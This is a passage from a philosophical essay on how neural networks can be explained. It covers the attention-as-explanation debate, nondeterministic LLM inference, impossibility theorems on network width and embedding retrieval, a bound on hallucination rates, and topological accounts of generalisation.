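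Machine learning strengthens Lange's objection, as Buijsman acknowledges, because developers have built tools that calculate these backward answers. Such a tool might look for the smallest change to a rejected loan application that would have led to acceptance. We can do the same with the working incubator network. At *x* = 1 the score is −1. The score is 1 at *x* = 3 and *x* = −3, and 3 is closer to where we started. The score does not explain the temperature, even though by the tool's standard the incubator would have been three degrees too hot if the score had been 1.

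Buijsman's own answer appeals to the order in which a computer executes a program. Any machine that runs the incubator network needs *x* before it can compute h₂, and h₂ before it can compute the score. Overwriting *x* before the machine uses it changes the score, but overwriting the score during a run leaves *x* the same. Similarly, the training data must exist before the training procedure can use them. He suggests that explanations of outputs can take their direction from the causal order in these concrete runs.

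This gives the right answer about the incubator, but it fits badly with the idea that a network is just a function. The function h₁ + h₂ − 2 is the same as |*x*| − 2, and over a fixed list of temperatures a program could look up the same scores in a table, without any hidden units. The first step and any dead unit for the engineer to find belong to a particular way of computing the function, not to the function itself.

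The argument from software does better here, because a specification can include an order of steps. But if the direction ultimately comes from what happens when machines carry out those steps, the explanation depends partly on causes. Buijsman also accepts that his answer does not cover theorems about networks, since a theorem is not a procedure that a machine executes.

### The attention experiments

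Grimsley also turned away from causal explanation in 2020, but he argued that networks are too complicated for anyone to locate the relevant causal relationships, not that they are abstract. Much of his evidence came from a 2019 debate about attention, when many language systems were recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time. An attention layer in such a network gave every word a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and the network based its answer on a weighted average of its internal representations of the words. Researchers often took the most heavily weighted words to be responsible for the answer.

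Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this assumption in *Attention is not Explanation*. One of their networks rated film reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and it gave 0.01 to a review that called the film a waste of time. The word "waste" had a high attention weight. Keeping the rest of the network fixed, Jain and Wallace searched for a very different set of weights and found one in which "was" had a high weight instead, but the rating was still 0.01. When they shuffled the original weights at random, the rating typically moved by only 0.006. Across their film reviews, the weights agreed only modestly with a measure of how sensitive the output was to each word, with an average rank correlation of about 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Grimsley reports a similar result from Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith, who deleted many of the most heavily weighted parts of the attention layer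 and got the same output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that training shapes the component that computes attention weights along with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained network would favour words like "was" across a whole set of reviews and still rate the reviews the same way. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention can provide *an* explanation even if it is not the only one.

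Wiegreffe and Pinter then tried to train such networks and found alternative attention weights, though less extreme ones than Jain and Wallace had found. To test whether these weights were as informative as the originals, they used them in a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights for every word, and only 0.700 with the alternative weights. On a task about types of anaemia, however, the alternative weights did just as well as the originals. Attention barely improved accuracy on two news tasks, so they set those tasks aside as poor tests of whether attention explains anything.

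The two teams were largely answering different questions. Jain and Wallace asked whether a particular output depends on the attention weights when everything else stays fixed, and in many cases it hardly did. Wiegreffe and Pinter asked whether training could have produced a network with different attention and the same behaviour. Grimsley conflates these questions when he says that ordinary training was equally likely to produce either set of weights. The original experiment does not show that.

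### Hard to survey, or nothing there?

Grimsley recognised that the critics of attention were using something like Woodward's account. He thought they had no right to it, for the following reasons:

1. A causal explanation must show how the output would change under surgical interventions (ones that meet Woodward's conditions).
2. A deep network has so many interconnected units that nobody can disentangle the value of one from the values of the others.
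3. Surgical interventions on a deep network are therefore impossible, and nobody can establish what depends on what.
4. So causal explanations of deep networks fail.

He made an exception for attention weights, accepting that Jain and Wallace, and also Serrano and Smith, had intervened on them surgically. It is hard to limit the exception to attention weights, because during a run they and the outputs of all other units are numbers in a computer's memory that a researcher can overwrite. Changing one unit's output also changes many later ones, but Woodward's conditions allow this because those changes lie on the path from the unit to the network's output.

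Activation patching, as in the experiment with the Colosseum and the Louvre, relies on this kind of change. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2026) also mentions ablation, which removes part of a network's processing, and activation steering, which alters internal values to control behaviour. Some of Grimsley's worry remains, however, because the same review reports that networks represent more features than they have units, so the features overlap. A researcher who changes one unit may therefore disturb several concepts at once, in which case an intervention that is surgical for the unit is not surgical for a concept such as "French city".

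Grimsley says that the weights of a deep network are "not human parsable" and infers that nobody can establish a pattern of dependence. This is the larger mistake, because an output can depend on the weights in ways that people cannot survey. In a network with a billion weights, a computer can calculate what a certain output would have been had any one weight been zero by running the network once. Nobody could read the billion results. Testing every pair of weights would add about 500 quadrillion more, and because the network is nonlinear, we could not get those by adding up the results for single weights. The output still depends on the weights, even if the table recording how is too long to read. Erasmus and colleagues are right to distinguish explanation from understanding here, although the whole table would be useless to a nurse who asked for an explanation.

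Grimsley's argument is also a problem for the non-causal counterfactual theory that he considers promising. He says that what-if claims become unintelligible when surgical intervention is impossible, but that theory relies on what-if claims as much as Woodward's does.

Grimsley also has doubts about non-causal explanations. In one of his examples, one network played the video game Frogger and a second network gave reasons for the first one's moves. Researchers had trained the second network on what human players said about their own moves. Its statements sounded plausible but did not describe what was happening inside the first network, and Grimsley refuses to call them explanations. His question about strawberries and bananas raises another doubt, about mathematical explanations.

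Another objection is that philosophers who think models can explain usually mean models of something else, such as a gas, whereas here the trained model is itself what needs explaining. This objection can be answered in simple cases, since |*x*| − 2 is a good model of the working incubator network. For large networks, Grimsley concludes that non-causal accounts are more promising than causal ones but that none yet succeeds.

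### Eighty answers to one prompt

If a network is a function, it should give the same output whenever it gets the same input. Language models seem to break this rule because the software normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities that the network calculates. But a user can turn the randomness off so that the software always picks the most probable token, and the same prompt should then produce the same text every time.

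Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times with random sampling turned off. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

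The differences begin with rounding. A computer that kept only three significant digits would round 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 and then adding another 4 would leave 1,000. Adding the two 4s first would give 8, and 1,008 would round to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result.

According to Thinking Machines Lab, the order of addition varies because of other people's requests. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and when the batch is small, the software may split one long sum among several cores so that none of them sits idle, which changes the order. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return exactly the same texts, but a user can't control what other people send. The lab rejects the common theory that the order varies because a chip's many cores finish their work at unpredictable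 times. A chip that repeats one matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result every time, and the calculations that a language model needs to produce text don't depend on which core finishes first.

The researchers then rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the size of the batch. After this change, all 1,000 texts were identical. The change is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and its result is good evidence for their diagnosis. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same diagnosis for another system that runs language models, but it builds on the earlier work and so adds little independent support.

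Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) provide separate evidence in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. They ran four smaller models with randomness turned off on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. In a more precise 32-bit format, its accuracy did not vary. They attribute the changes in the order of calculations to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this explanation, but the measurements in the paper fit either account. The paper also shows how a tiny error can change the text a model produces. In one run, the word "know" was about six percentage points more probable than "have", while in another, "have" was more probable by a hundredth of a percentage point.

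The function from prompts to texts cannot explain why eight of the Feynman texts contained "New York City", because the prompt and the weights were the same in all 1,000 runs and a function gives one output for one input. The function may explain why the texts diverged at that word and not earlier, if the two continuations were almost equally probable there. To explain why a particular run produced one continuation rather than the other, we need to know about the load on the server, an ordinary cause that anyone could change by sending the server more requests.

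Buijsman's proviso about bugs and malfunctions doesn't cover this case, because the chips rounded every sum as their designers intended. If he called the dependence on batch size a bug, hardly any user would ever have interacted with the abstract network, since Thinking Machines Lab says that nearly all services that run language models have the same dependence.

He could instead define a larger function that takes the prompt, everybody else's requests and the details of the hardware, and returns the right text for every run. But a function that depended on strangers' requests and changed whenever the company bought new chips would no longer be what people mean by a trained network. It also wouldn't explain why the server was busy at that moment. Erasmus and colleagues can handle the case more easily. They let an explanation stop at units and layers only until there is a sign that the output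 depends on something lower down, and eighty texts from one prompt are such a sign.

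## Impossibility theorems as explanations of network failures

Server load can change a language model's wording, but it can't fix an incubator alarm that has only one working unit, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. If one sum is larger than another, it is still at least as large after rounding. The score that a real chip computes therefore never reverses direction as the temperature rises, so the colleague's proof applies to the physical alarm as well as to the mathematical function.

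Researchers have proved similar theorems about much larger systems. According to such a theorem, no network of a certain design can do a certain job, whatever its weights. Networks also fail at jobs they could have learned, and the theorem does not explain those failures, even when the job is similar to the one it covers.

### Three intervals on a line

The AI researcher Christopher Olah worked out two small cases that philosophers have since taken up. In the simpler one, Olah (2014), in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, asks a network to sort numbers into two classes:

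> A = [−1/3, 1/3]
> B = [−1, −2/3] ∪ [2/3, 1]

Class A sits in the middle, with class B on both sides. Suppose every hidden layer has one unit, and its activation function is monotonic, meaning that it never reverses direction. ReLU and the sigmoid, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), are both monotonic. The colleague's proof then holds for any number of layers, because each extra layer only applies another monotonic function. The task requires the score to be on one side of a cut-off when *x* = 0 and on the other side when *x* is −1 or 1, which no such network can achieve.

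The proof also sets an upper limit on such a network's accuracy. Because its score never reverses direction, the inputs it assigns to A all lie on one side of a single point. If the data are spread evenly along the intervals, the best such network classifies all of A and half of B correctly, an accuracy of 75 per cent.

With two units in one layer, the job becomes easy. One unit can switch on at −1/2 and the other at 1/2, and the network subtracts the second from the first:

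> f(x) = s(20(x + 1/2)) − s(20(x − 1/2))

| x | First unit | Second unit | f(x) | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.9999 | A |
| 1/3 | 1.0000 | 0.0344 | 0.9656 | A |
| 2/3 | 1.0000 | 0.9656 | 0.0344 | B |
| 1 | 1.0000 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | B |

The function f takes the same value at −*x* as at *x*, and it falls steadily as *x* moves away from zero. The four rows are therefore enough to bound f at every point in both classes. It is at least 0.96 on A and at most 0.04 on B, so a cut-off of 0.5 separates them.

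### A disc inside a ring

Olah's other case is two-dimensional. Class A is a disc of radius 1/3, and class B is a ring around it, between radii 2/3 and 1. He claims that a network of any depth needs a layer with at least three units to separate them.

His proof is for activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh, which never give two different inputs the same output. In a network whose layers all have two units, each layer applies a linear transformation to the plane, shifts the result, and then applies the activation function to each coordinate.

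If no linear transformation flattens the plane, every layer is a homeomorphism, which stretches and bends the plane without tearing it or gluing parts of it together. The image of the ring therefore still surrounds the image of the disc at the last layer, where the network has to separate the classes with a straight line. No line can do this. If the disc's image lies on one side of a line, a ray from a point in that image directly away from the line must cross the ring's image, so part of the ring's image is on the same side as the disc's.

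If a layer flattens the plane, it collapses every line in one direction to a single point. The ring still surrounds the disc before that layer, so a line in that direction through a point of the disc also passes through a point of the ring. The layer gives these two points the same output, and no later layer can separate them. A layer with only one unit flattens the plane in the same way.

Three units are enough because they give the network another dimension, in which it can lift the disc out of the ring.

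Olah trained a network with too few units on this task, and it reached 80 per cent accuracy. He notes that such a network can stretch the tangled region very thin, so that few points fall on the wrong side, and he suspects that it could get arbitrarily close to perfect accuracy. On the line, by contrast, the one-unit network can never exceed 75 per cent on evenly spread data.

### Johnson's theorem

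Olah's proof does not cover ReLU, which sends all negative numbers to zero. *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (Johnson, 2018) proves a more general result that does. The theorem is about level sets, which are sets of inputs that receive the same score. A classifier's decision boundary is the level set where the score equals the cut-off.

Suppose the input has *n* dimensions, with *n* at least 2, and no hidden layer has more than *n* units. Suppose also that each layer receives input only from the layer before it, and that the activation function is uniformly continuous and is a uniform limit of continuous one-to-one functions. Then the network cannot approximate any function that has a level set with a bounded connected piece. In two dimensions, this means it can't draw a boundary that closes into a loop around the disc. (The theorem needs at least two dimensions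 because on a line a level set can be a single point, which is already bounded. Olah's three intervals need their own proof.)

Johnson's proof has three stages:

1. **Tidy up the network.** ReLU has a flat stretch, and some weight matrices flatten the space. Johnson tilts the flat stretch very slightly and nudges the weights, so that every layer becomes one-to-one. Within any bounded region, he can make the resulting change in the score as small as he likes.
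2. **Find the level sets of the tidy network.** Everything before its final step maps the input space, without folding or tearing, onto an open region. In two dimensions, the final step gives equal scores along straight lines. The inputs with a given score therefore correspond to the part of a straight line that lies inside the region. That part has no end points within the region, and it doesn't close up, so the matching curve in the input plane must run off to infinity.
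3. **Take the limit.** If a target function had a closed loop as a level set, a close enough approximation would have a level curve that starts near the loop and runs off to infinity. It would have to cross places where the target's values are clearly different, so it wouldn't be a close approximation after all.

To illustrate this, Johnson trained two networks on a cluster of points surrounded by a ring of other points. One had six hidden layers of two units each, and its decision boundary curved most of the way around the cluster but left a narrow gap. The other had a single hidden layer of three units, and its boundary formed a closed loop.

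Johnson also remarks that any function on a set of separate points can be extended to the whole space in a way that respects his constraint. A test set contains finitely many points, so a boundary could enter the ring through a gap between two of them, go around the disc and leave through the same gap. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a perfect score on such a test. It explains why the narrow network's boundary wasn't a closed loop, but explaining an accuracy of 80 per cent on a finite sample would also require knowing how training went.

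Johnson's theorem also depends on each layer receiving input only from the previous layer. Johnson cites a 2003 result by Raúl Rojas that networks with a single unit in each layer can separate any two classes of separate points if every unit also receives the original input. *A Survey on Universal Approximation Theorems* (2024) lists a paper that proves a similar result for residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, even when their hidden layers have one unit. Modern language models have residual connections, so counting the units in a hidden layer is not enough to apply Johnson's theorem to them.

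### What a missing unit explains

Rabiza treats Olah's line example as a simple case of topological explanation. He applies a schema from the philosopher Daniel Kostić, on which a topological property explains an outcome if four conditions hold: the system has the property, the outcome occurs, the outcome would have been different if the property had been different, and citing the property answers the question of why the outcome occurred. Here the property is having one hidden unit, and the outcome is the failure to classify the data. Rabiza says the third condition holds because a network with two or more hidden units would have classified the data accurately.

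When a two-unit network succeeds, its width is only part of the reason. The theorem and the formula for *f* together show that success is impossible with one unit and possible with two, but not that training will find the right weights. A two-unit network whose units have identical weights computes nothing that one unit couldn't, and the broken incubator alarm had two units but failed because one of them was dead.

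Rabiza also generalises from the two cases to a rule that data in *n* dimensions cannot be classified without *n* + 1 units in the hidden layer. The rule is false when a straight boundary can separate the classes. For example, if A were everything below −1/3 and B everything above 1/3, the single unit s(20*x*) would separate them. The two cases need an extra unit because one class lies on both sides of the other, or surrounds it.

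The obstacle on the line also depends on the activation functions, which Rabiza describes as smooth and monotonic in his example. Without that condition, the obstacle disappears. Many language models have used GELU, which dips slightly below zero before it rises. It equals *z*Φ(*z*), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. A single GELU unit with input 1.8*x* − 1 has an output below −0.08 everywhere on A and above −0.04 everywhere on B, so one unit is enough to separate Olah's two classes.

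We can repair the explanation by using it to explain instead why *no* weights would let this network classify the data. It should also cite the activation function and the arrangement of the classes, as well as the width.

| Change to the one-unit sigmoid network | Could some weights classify the data? |
| --- | --- |
| Put a second unit in the layer | Yes |
| Replace the sigmoid with GELU | Yes |
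| Move all of class B to one side of A | Yes |
| Add more layers of one unit | No |
| Train for longer, or on more examples | No |

This is a good explanation by Jansson and Saatsi's standard, because an engineer can learn from it which changes would help and which would not. Rabiza also classes the case as an explanation by constraint in Lange's sense. The repaired version fits that description, because mathematics alone rules out success given the design and the task.

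The example's importance for real networks is less clear. Olah thought it unlikely that pictures of cats completely surround pictures of dogs in the space of images, though he considered other tangles, such as two linked rings, more plausible. In May 2025 he commented on the essay *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), which builds on his post. He wrote that in a decade of trying to understand networks, he had found the topological perspective useful in places but hadn't made much progress with it.

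### How many documents fit in a vector

A more recent theorem concerns widely used search systems in which an embedding model turns each document and each query into a vector of *d* numbers, where *d* is called the embedding dimension. The system scores every document by the inner product of its vector with the query's (the sum of the products of matching entries) and returns the *k* documents with the highest scores. In most large search systems, *d* is below about 1,000.

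Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how large *d* must be if every possible set of *k* documents is to be the right answer to some query. They assume that all vectors have length 1 and that each relevant document outscores each irrelevant one by at least 2γ, where γ is called the margin. Their lower bound for *n* documents is

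> d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* documents from *n*. The proof is short:

1. Take two different sets of *k* documents. Some document *i* belongs only to the first set, and some document *j* belongs only to the second.
2. The query for the first set scores *i* above *j* by at least 2γ, and the query for the second set scores *j* above *i* by at least 2γ.
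3. Two document vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart. The query vectors can only disagree this much about *i* and *j* if they are themselves at least 2γ apart.
4. Draw a ball of radius γ around every query vector. The balls don't overlap, and all of them fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ.
5. In *d* dimensions, the large ball has ((1 + γ)/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so there can be no more queries than that.

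With a margin of 0.1 and a million documents, the bound is 12 dimensions for pairs, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000.

Weller and colleagues then built a data set called LIMIT to test actual models. It contains 50,000 short descriptions of people and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct answers. The correct answers come from a pool of 46 people, and the queries cover nearly every pair. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20 per cent of the correct documents among their top 100, although the task looks trivial. On a smaller version with only the 46 relevant documents, the best model returned fewer than 60 per cent of the correct documents in its top two. By contrast, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when it could read the 46 documents and the queries together.

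The models in the experiment had far more dimensions than the theorem's formula requires, so the theorem did not predict their failure. At a margin of 0.1, the formula requires three dimensions for all pairs of 46 documents, and only nine for all pairs of 50,000. The models had between 1,024 and 4,096.

A lower bound can be far too low, so Weller and colleagues also measured how many dimensions were enough in practice. They dropped the language model and adjusted the vectors directly until they gave the right answers, which took only 12 dimensions for the 46 documents. They acknowledge this and suggest that the models have other weaknesses. Their evidence that dimension still matters is that the models performed better with more dimensions. They also extrapolated a curve from small experiments, which suggests that a 1,024-dimensional embedding could handle all pairs of about four million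 documents. That is fewer documents than web search involves, but LIMIT is within that range.

### The replies of 2026

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, looked more closely at the role of the margin. If relevant documents only have to score higher by *some* amount, however small, then 2*k* + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents. This older result has a neat construction. Give each document its own number *t*, and let its vector be (1, t, t², …, t^(2k)). An inner product with this vector is then a polynomial in *t*. For any *k* chosen documents, take the polynomial

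> ε − (t − t₁)²(t − t₂)² … (t − tₖ)²

It equals ε at each chosen document, and if ε is small enough it is negative at all the others. Five dimensions therefore suffice for all pairs, whether there are 46 documents or a billion. (Rescaling the vectors to length 1 doesn't change which scores are positive.)

However, the scores may differ by almost nothing. For pairs among a million documents, the guaranteed margin in this construction is about 4 × 10⁻²⁶, which is too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to detect between numbers near 1. A realistic version of the theorem therefore needs a margin. Bangachev and colleagues prove that when *n* is much larger than *k*, the largest achievable margin is about 1/(2√k), in any number of dimensions. A dimension of order *k* log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient to come within a constant factor of that margin for every set of *k* documents.

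This ceiling undermines some of the most striking figures from Weller and colleagues. For sets of 100 documents, the largest possible margin is about 0.05. A margin of 0.1 is impossible in any dimension, so the lower bound of 425 dimensions for that margin is only vacuously true. At a margin of 0.05, the formula gives about 335. Designers can conclude from the theory that the dimension must grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant documents, but only with the logarithm of the collection's size.

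Neither theorem shows why real models do badly on LIMIT. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) separates two possible reasons. The document vectors may be arranged so that no query vector could pick out the right documents, or a suitable query vector may exist but the query encoder, which turns queries into vectors, doesn't produce it.

To find out, they kept the document vectors fixed and used the right answers to search for the best possible vector for each query. Across 20 data sets, including LIMIT, these vectors retrieved at least 95 per cent of the relevant documents in nearly every case, even with a lightweight model with 768 dimensions. The outlier was a collection on Covid-19 in which a typical query had 529 relevant documents. Trained query encoders rarely retrieved more than half of the relevant documents for new queries, and often less than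 a quarter.

On LIMIT, a fine-tuned embedding model learned its training queries perfectly but retrieved only 6.8 per cent of the relevant documents for new ones. Every relevant document had appeared in training, so unfamiliar documents didn't cause the failure. A model that keeps several vectors per text and matches them individually retrieved 99.8 per cent. The dimension theorem doesn't explain the failure in this experiment, because the embedding dimension was more than large enough for correct retrieval.

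The bound may still explain failures elsewhere, for example in a system with 300 dimensions that had to return any set of 100 documents from a million with a margin of 0.05. Anyone who uses the bound as an explanation has to check that it requires more dimensions than the system has.

### What networks can represent and what they learn

Theorems can also explain failures of learning. Wikum and colleagues constructed a retrieval task that a small network with one hidden layer could perform perfectly, but that is extremely hard to learn. Each query is a list of keywords, and the right documents depend on whether certain groups of keywords contain an odd or an even number of matches. The learner isn't told which groups matter. Two queries that differ in one word can need completely different documents, so getting close to the right rule barely improves the results.

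Wikum and colleagues prove that, for some retrieval tasks, any learner that sees the training data only through averages with limited precision would need exponentially many such averages to beat random guessing. Ordinary training resembles such a learner under certain conditions, because each step averages over a batch of examples. They do not show that LIMIT is one of these tasks, and they present the theorem as evidence of a possible barrier.

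A similar distinction applies to transformers, the design behind most language models. One example is the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, where changing any single digit changes the answer. A transformer can compute this function for strings of a given length, so no theorem about what transformers can represent would explain why trained ones do badly at it. In 2024 Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin proved that transformers whose output is sensitive to many parts of the input occupy isolated points in the space of weights, so small changes to the weights disrupt the computation. Training therefore tends to settle on less sensitive functions, which may fit the training strings but fail on longer ones.

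This answers a different why-question from Johnson's theorem. No training procedure will help if a network can't represent a function. When the function occupies a tiny, isolated region, a training procedure will probably miss it, but somebody could still set the weights by hand. Since the mathematics describes only the landscape, the explanation must also include how training searches it from a typical starting point. By the test for explanations of networks given earlier, this makes the explanation only partly mathematical.

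### False statements from calibrated models

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they make false statements with apparent confidence. In 2025 Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang derived a lower bound on the rate of hallucination. They argued that a model that rarely produced falsehoods could also be used to judge whether statements are true, so models must produce some falsehoods where truth is hard to judge.

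Here is a simplified version of the argument. Suppose there are *T* true statements and *F* false ones, and the training text contains only true ones. The model gives each statement some probability of being produced. We can use the model as a classifier that accepts a statement if its probability is above 1/*F* and rejects it otherwise. We test the classifier on a mixture of half true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half false statements, chosen at random.

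1. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a share *a* of the false statements. There are *aF* of them and each has a probability above 1/*F*, so together the model produces them with a probability of at least *a*.
2. Suppose it wrongly rejects a share *r* of the true statements drawn from the training text. If the model is calibrated in the relevant sense, its own output falls below the cut-off about as often as the training text does. Call the difference δ. The model then produces statements below the cut-off with a probability of at least *r* − δ.
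3. At most *T*/*F* of that probability can belong to true statements, because there are *T* of them and each has a probability of at most 1/*F*. The rest belongs to false ones.
4. The judge's error rate on the mixture is *M* = (*a* + *r*)/2. Adding up the falsehoods gives

> rate of false statements ≥ 2M − T/F − δ

With birthdays, for example, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so *T*/*F* is about 0.003. If the judge is wrong 10 per cent of the time and δ is zero, nearly 20 per cent of the model's statements will be false. Judging is especially hard for arbitrary facts that the training text rarely mentions. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and his co-authors expect the model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

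"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a large language model that was asked three times for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Kalai, and gave three different wrong dates. This is a weak test of the bound, because DeepSeek-V3 had gone through further training after learning to predict text, which can damage calibration. Three answers about one person are also little evidence about an error rate.

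The inequality can be proved without facts about training, but using it to explain hallucinations requires them. Kalai and his co-authors argue that δ will be small in a model trained only to predict text, because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss by rescaling its probabilities. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would make no false statements, and it would escape the bound because its output would look nothing like the training text. The theorem therefore explains why calibrated models hallucinate when they can't tell true from false, but it doesn't show that all language models must. To explain why many models are calibrated, we have to look at how people train them.

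Buijsman gives another example of an explanation by constraint, a theorem about fairness. When a condition is more common in one group than in another, no imperfect risk score can meet three requirements at once: the scores match the true rates within each group, people with the condition have the same average score in both groups, and people without the condition also have the same average score in both groups.

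### Why success doesn't explain width

Suppose a network with tanh units and ordinary layers separates the disc from the ring. By Olah's theorem, some layer must have at least three units. This derivation is as valid as the one from a narrow network to its failure, since each is the contrapositive of the other. But the layer has that many units because an engineer chose its width, not because the network separates the classes.

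Carl Craver and Mark Povich made this objection to Lange in 2017. They argued that reversed derivations seem to meet his criterion just as well. If Mother had divided her strawberries evenly among three children, it would follow that she didn't have 23, but her success wouldn't explain why she didn't have 23.

Lange replied that the reversals don't meet this requirement, because they rely on conditions that the question doesn't take for granted. When we ask why a narrow network failed, we take its width for granted as part of what makes it the network in question. But when we ask why a network has a three-unit layer, its later success at sorting points isn't part of what makes it that network, so the answer can't assume that success.

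This gives the right verdict, but it makes the direction of explanation depend on how someone frames the question. Suppose a company archives only the networks that pass the disc-and-ring test, and a visitor asks why every network in the archive has a layer of at least three units. Success is now part of the question, and the theorem gives a good answer, since narrower networks couldn't have passed the test. The theorem explains the make-up of the archive, but not why any particular network has three units. Similarly, a height requirement explains why everyone on a ride is tall, but not why any particular rider grew tall. So Lange's reply still holds, provided we are careful about which fact the question concerns.

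Jansson and Saatsi, like Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, would instead check that the explaining fact determines the fact it explains, but not the reverse. This test works for a one-unit network that fails on Olah's three intervals. Having one unit guarantees failure, but wide networks also fail when training goes badly, so failure doesn't imply that a network has one unit.

The test gives the wrong result for a network that succeeds. Suppose we only distinguish networks with one unit in every layer from wider ones. A wider network may still fail, but any network that succeeds must be wider. The test therefore implies that the network's success explains its width, which is backwards.

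If we try to avoid this by explaining only whether success is *possible*, as in the repaired version of Rabiza's example, then each fact determines the other. With these data and sigmoid units, success is impossible if every layer has one unit and possible otherwise, so the test can't show which fact explains the other. Lange's 2021 objection about fully described cases also applies to the Mother example, because if each of the three children gets seven strawberries and two are left over, you can work out that there were 23.

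Buijsman uses the order in which a machine executes a program to give explanations of outputs their direction, but this solution helps only with individual networks. An engineer chose the width of this network before training and testing it, so the causal order runs from width to failure. That order doesn't extend to the theorem itself, so Buijsman concludes that different non-causal explanations probably get their direction from different sources.

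He also considers Poggiolesi and Genco's proposal that mathematical explanations go from simpler concepts to more complex ones built from them. He rejects it as a general account, because a network's output needn't be a more complex concept than its input. For theorems about width, though, something like it seems right. We can say how many units a network has without mentioning which functions it can compute, but we can't define the set of those functions without first specifying the network's units, connections and activation function. So the limit on what narrow networks can do depends by definition on their design, and not vice versa.

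## Topological and information-theoretic explanations of generalisation

Width theorems, which can show that no weights would let a network do a certain job, can't explain why a network that could have just memorised its training examples does well on new ones. Researchers have looked for an explanation in abstract properties that very different networks could share. Some study the shape of a network's wiring or of the patterns inside it, and others measure how much information its layers keep about the input. If generalisation depends on such a property, one explanation could cover many networks with different weights.

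### Kostić's third condition

Rabiza judges the topological proposals by Kostić's schema, which he also applied to Olah's one-unit network. The explanatory property may concern connections, such as the number of steps between two units, or shape, such as the number of holes in a cloud of points.

The third of the schema's four conditions, that the outcome would have been different if the property had been different, is the hardest to meet. Finding that accurate networks tend to share a topological property doesn't show that their accuracy depends on it, just as a barometer falling before every storm doesn't show that storms depend on barometers. For Olah's network, a proof shows that this condition is met. The studies of generalisation that Rabiza reviews have no such proof, so they need other evidence. Where nobody has intervened on the property, he accepts simulations, converging results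 and plausible reasoning about how the system works. Plausible reasoning is the weakest of these, because it is easy to produce after seeing the correlation.

### Ten thousand wiring diagrams

Stier and Granitzer (2019), in *Structural Analysis of Sparse Neural Networks*, tested how well a network's wiring predicts its accuracy. They generated 10,000 random graphs with 50 to 500 vertices each, directed the edges so that no path formed a loop, and placed each graph between an input layer and an output layer. They trained the resulting networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict a network's accuracy from the properties of its graph. The forest accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in accuracy on graphs held back from the fitting.

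Rabiza focuses on one of these properties, the variance in eccentricity. The eccentricity of a point is its distance from the point furthest away. In a chain of three points, the two ends have eccentricity 2 and the middle has 1, so the variance is 2/9. In a triangle, every point has eccentricity 1, so the variance is zero. High variance means a network mixes short and long routes. Rabiza argues that short routes help training signals travel and long ones allow more processing steps, so a network with less variance would have been less accurate. He concludes that the eccentricity distribution explains the accuracy.

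Stier and Granitzer's figures don't support this. In their random forest, the number of sinks (points with no outgoing connections) had 91 per cent of the total feature importance, while eccentricity variance had 0.2 per cent. The sinks feed the output layer, and some graphs had only one, so those networks apparently had to fit everything they passed on about a digit into a single number, which is a limit on width rather than on the mixture of routes.

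A random forest may, however, neglect a feature that overlaps with another. When Stier and Granitzer kept only four counts (points, connections, sinks, and sources, which have no incoming connections), the share of variation accounted for fell only from 97.1 to 96.6 per cent. Without the counts, the remaining features still accounted for 93.1 per cent, and eccentricity variance became one of the most important. Eccentricity variance most likely predicts accuracy mainly because it varies with the counts.

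Building 10,000 networks was an experiment, but it was not an intervention on eccentricity under Woodward's conditions, because every new graph changed the sinks, connections and routes at once. A better test would compare graphs that match on all four counts but differ in eccentricity variance.

### Finding holes in a cloud of points

Rabiza's other two cases use persistent homology, a method for detecting loops and other holes in a set of points. The points might be, for example, the four corners of a square with sides of length 1. The method draws a line between any two points no more than a distance *r* apart, and fills in a triangle whenever all three of its sides are present. It does this as *r* grows.

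| Distance r | Lines drawn | Separate pieces | Loops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 | None | 4 | 0 |
| From 1 to just under 1.41 | The four sides | 1 | 1 |
| 1.41 and above | The sides and both diagonals | 1 | 0 |

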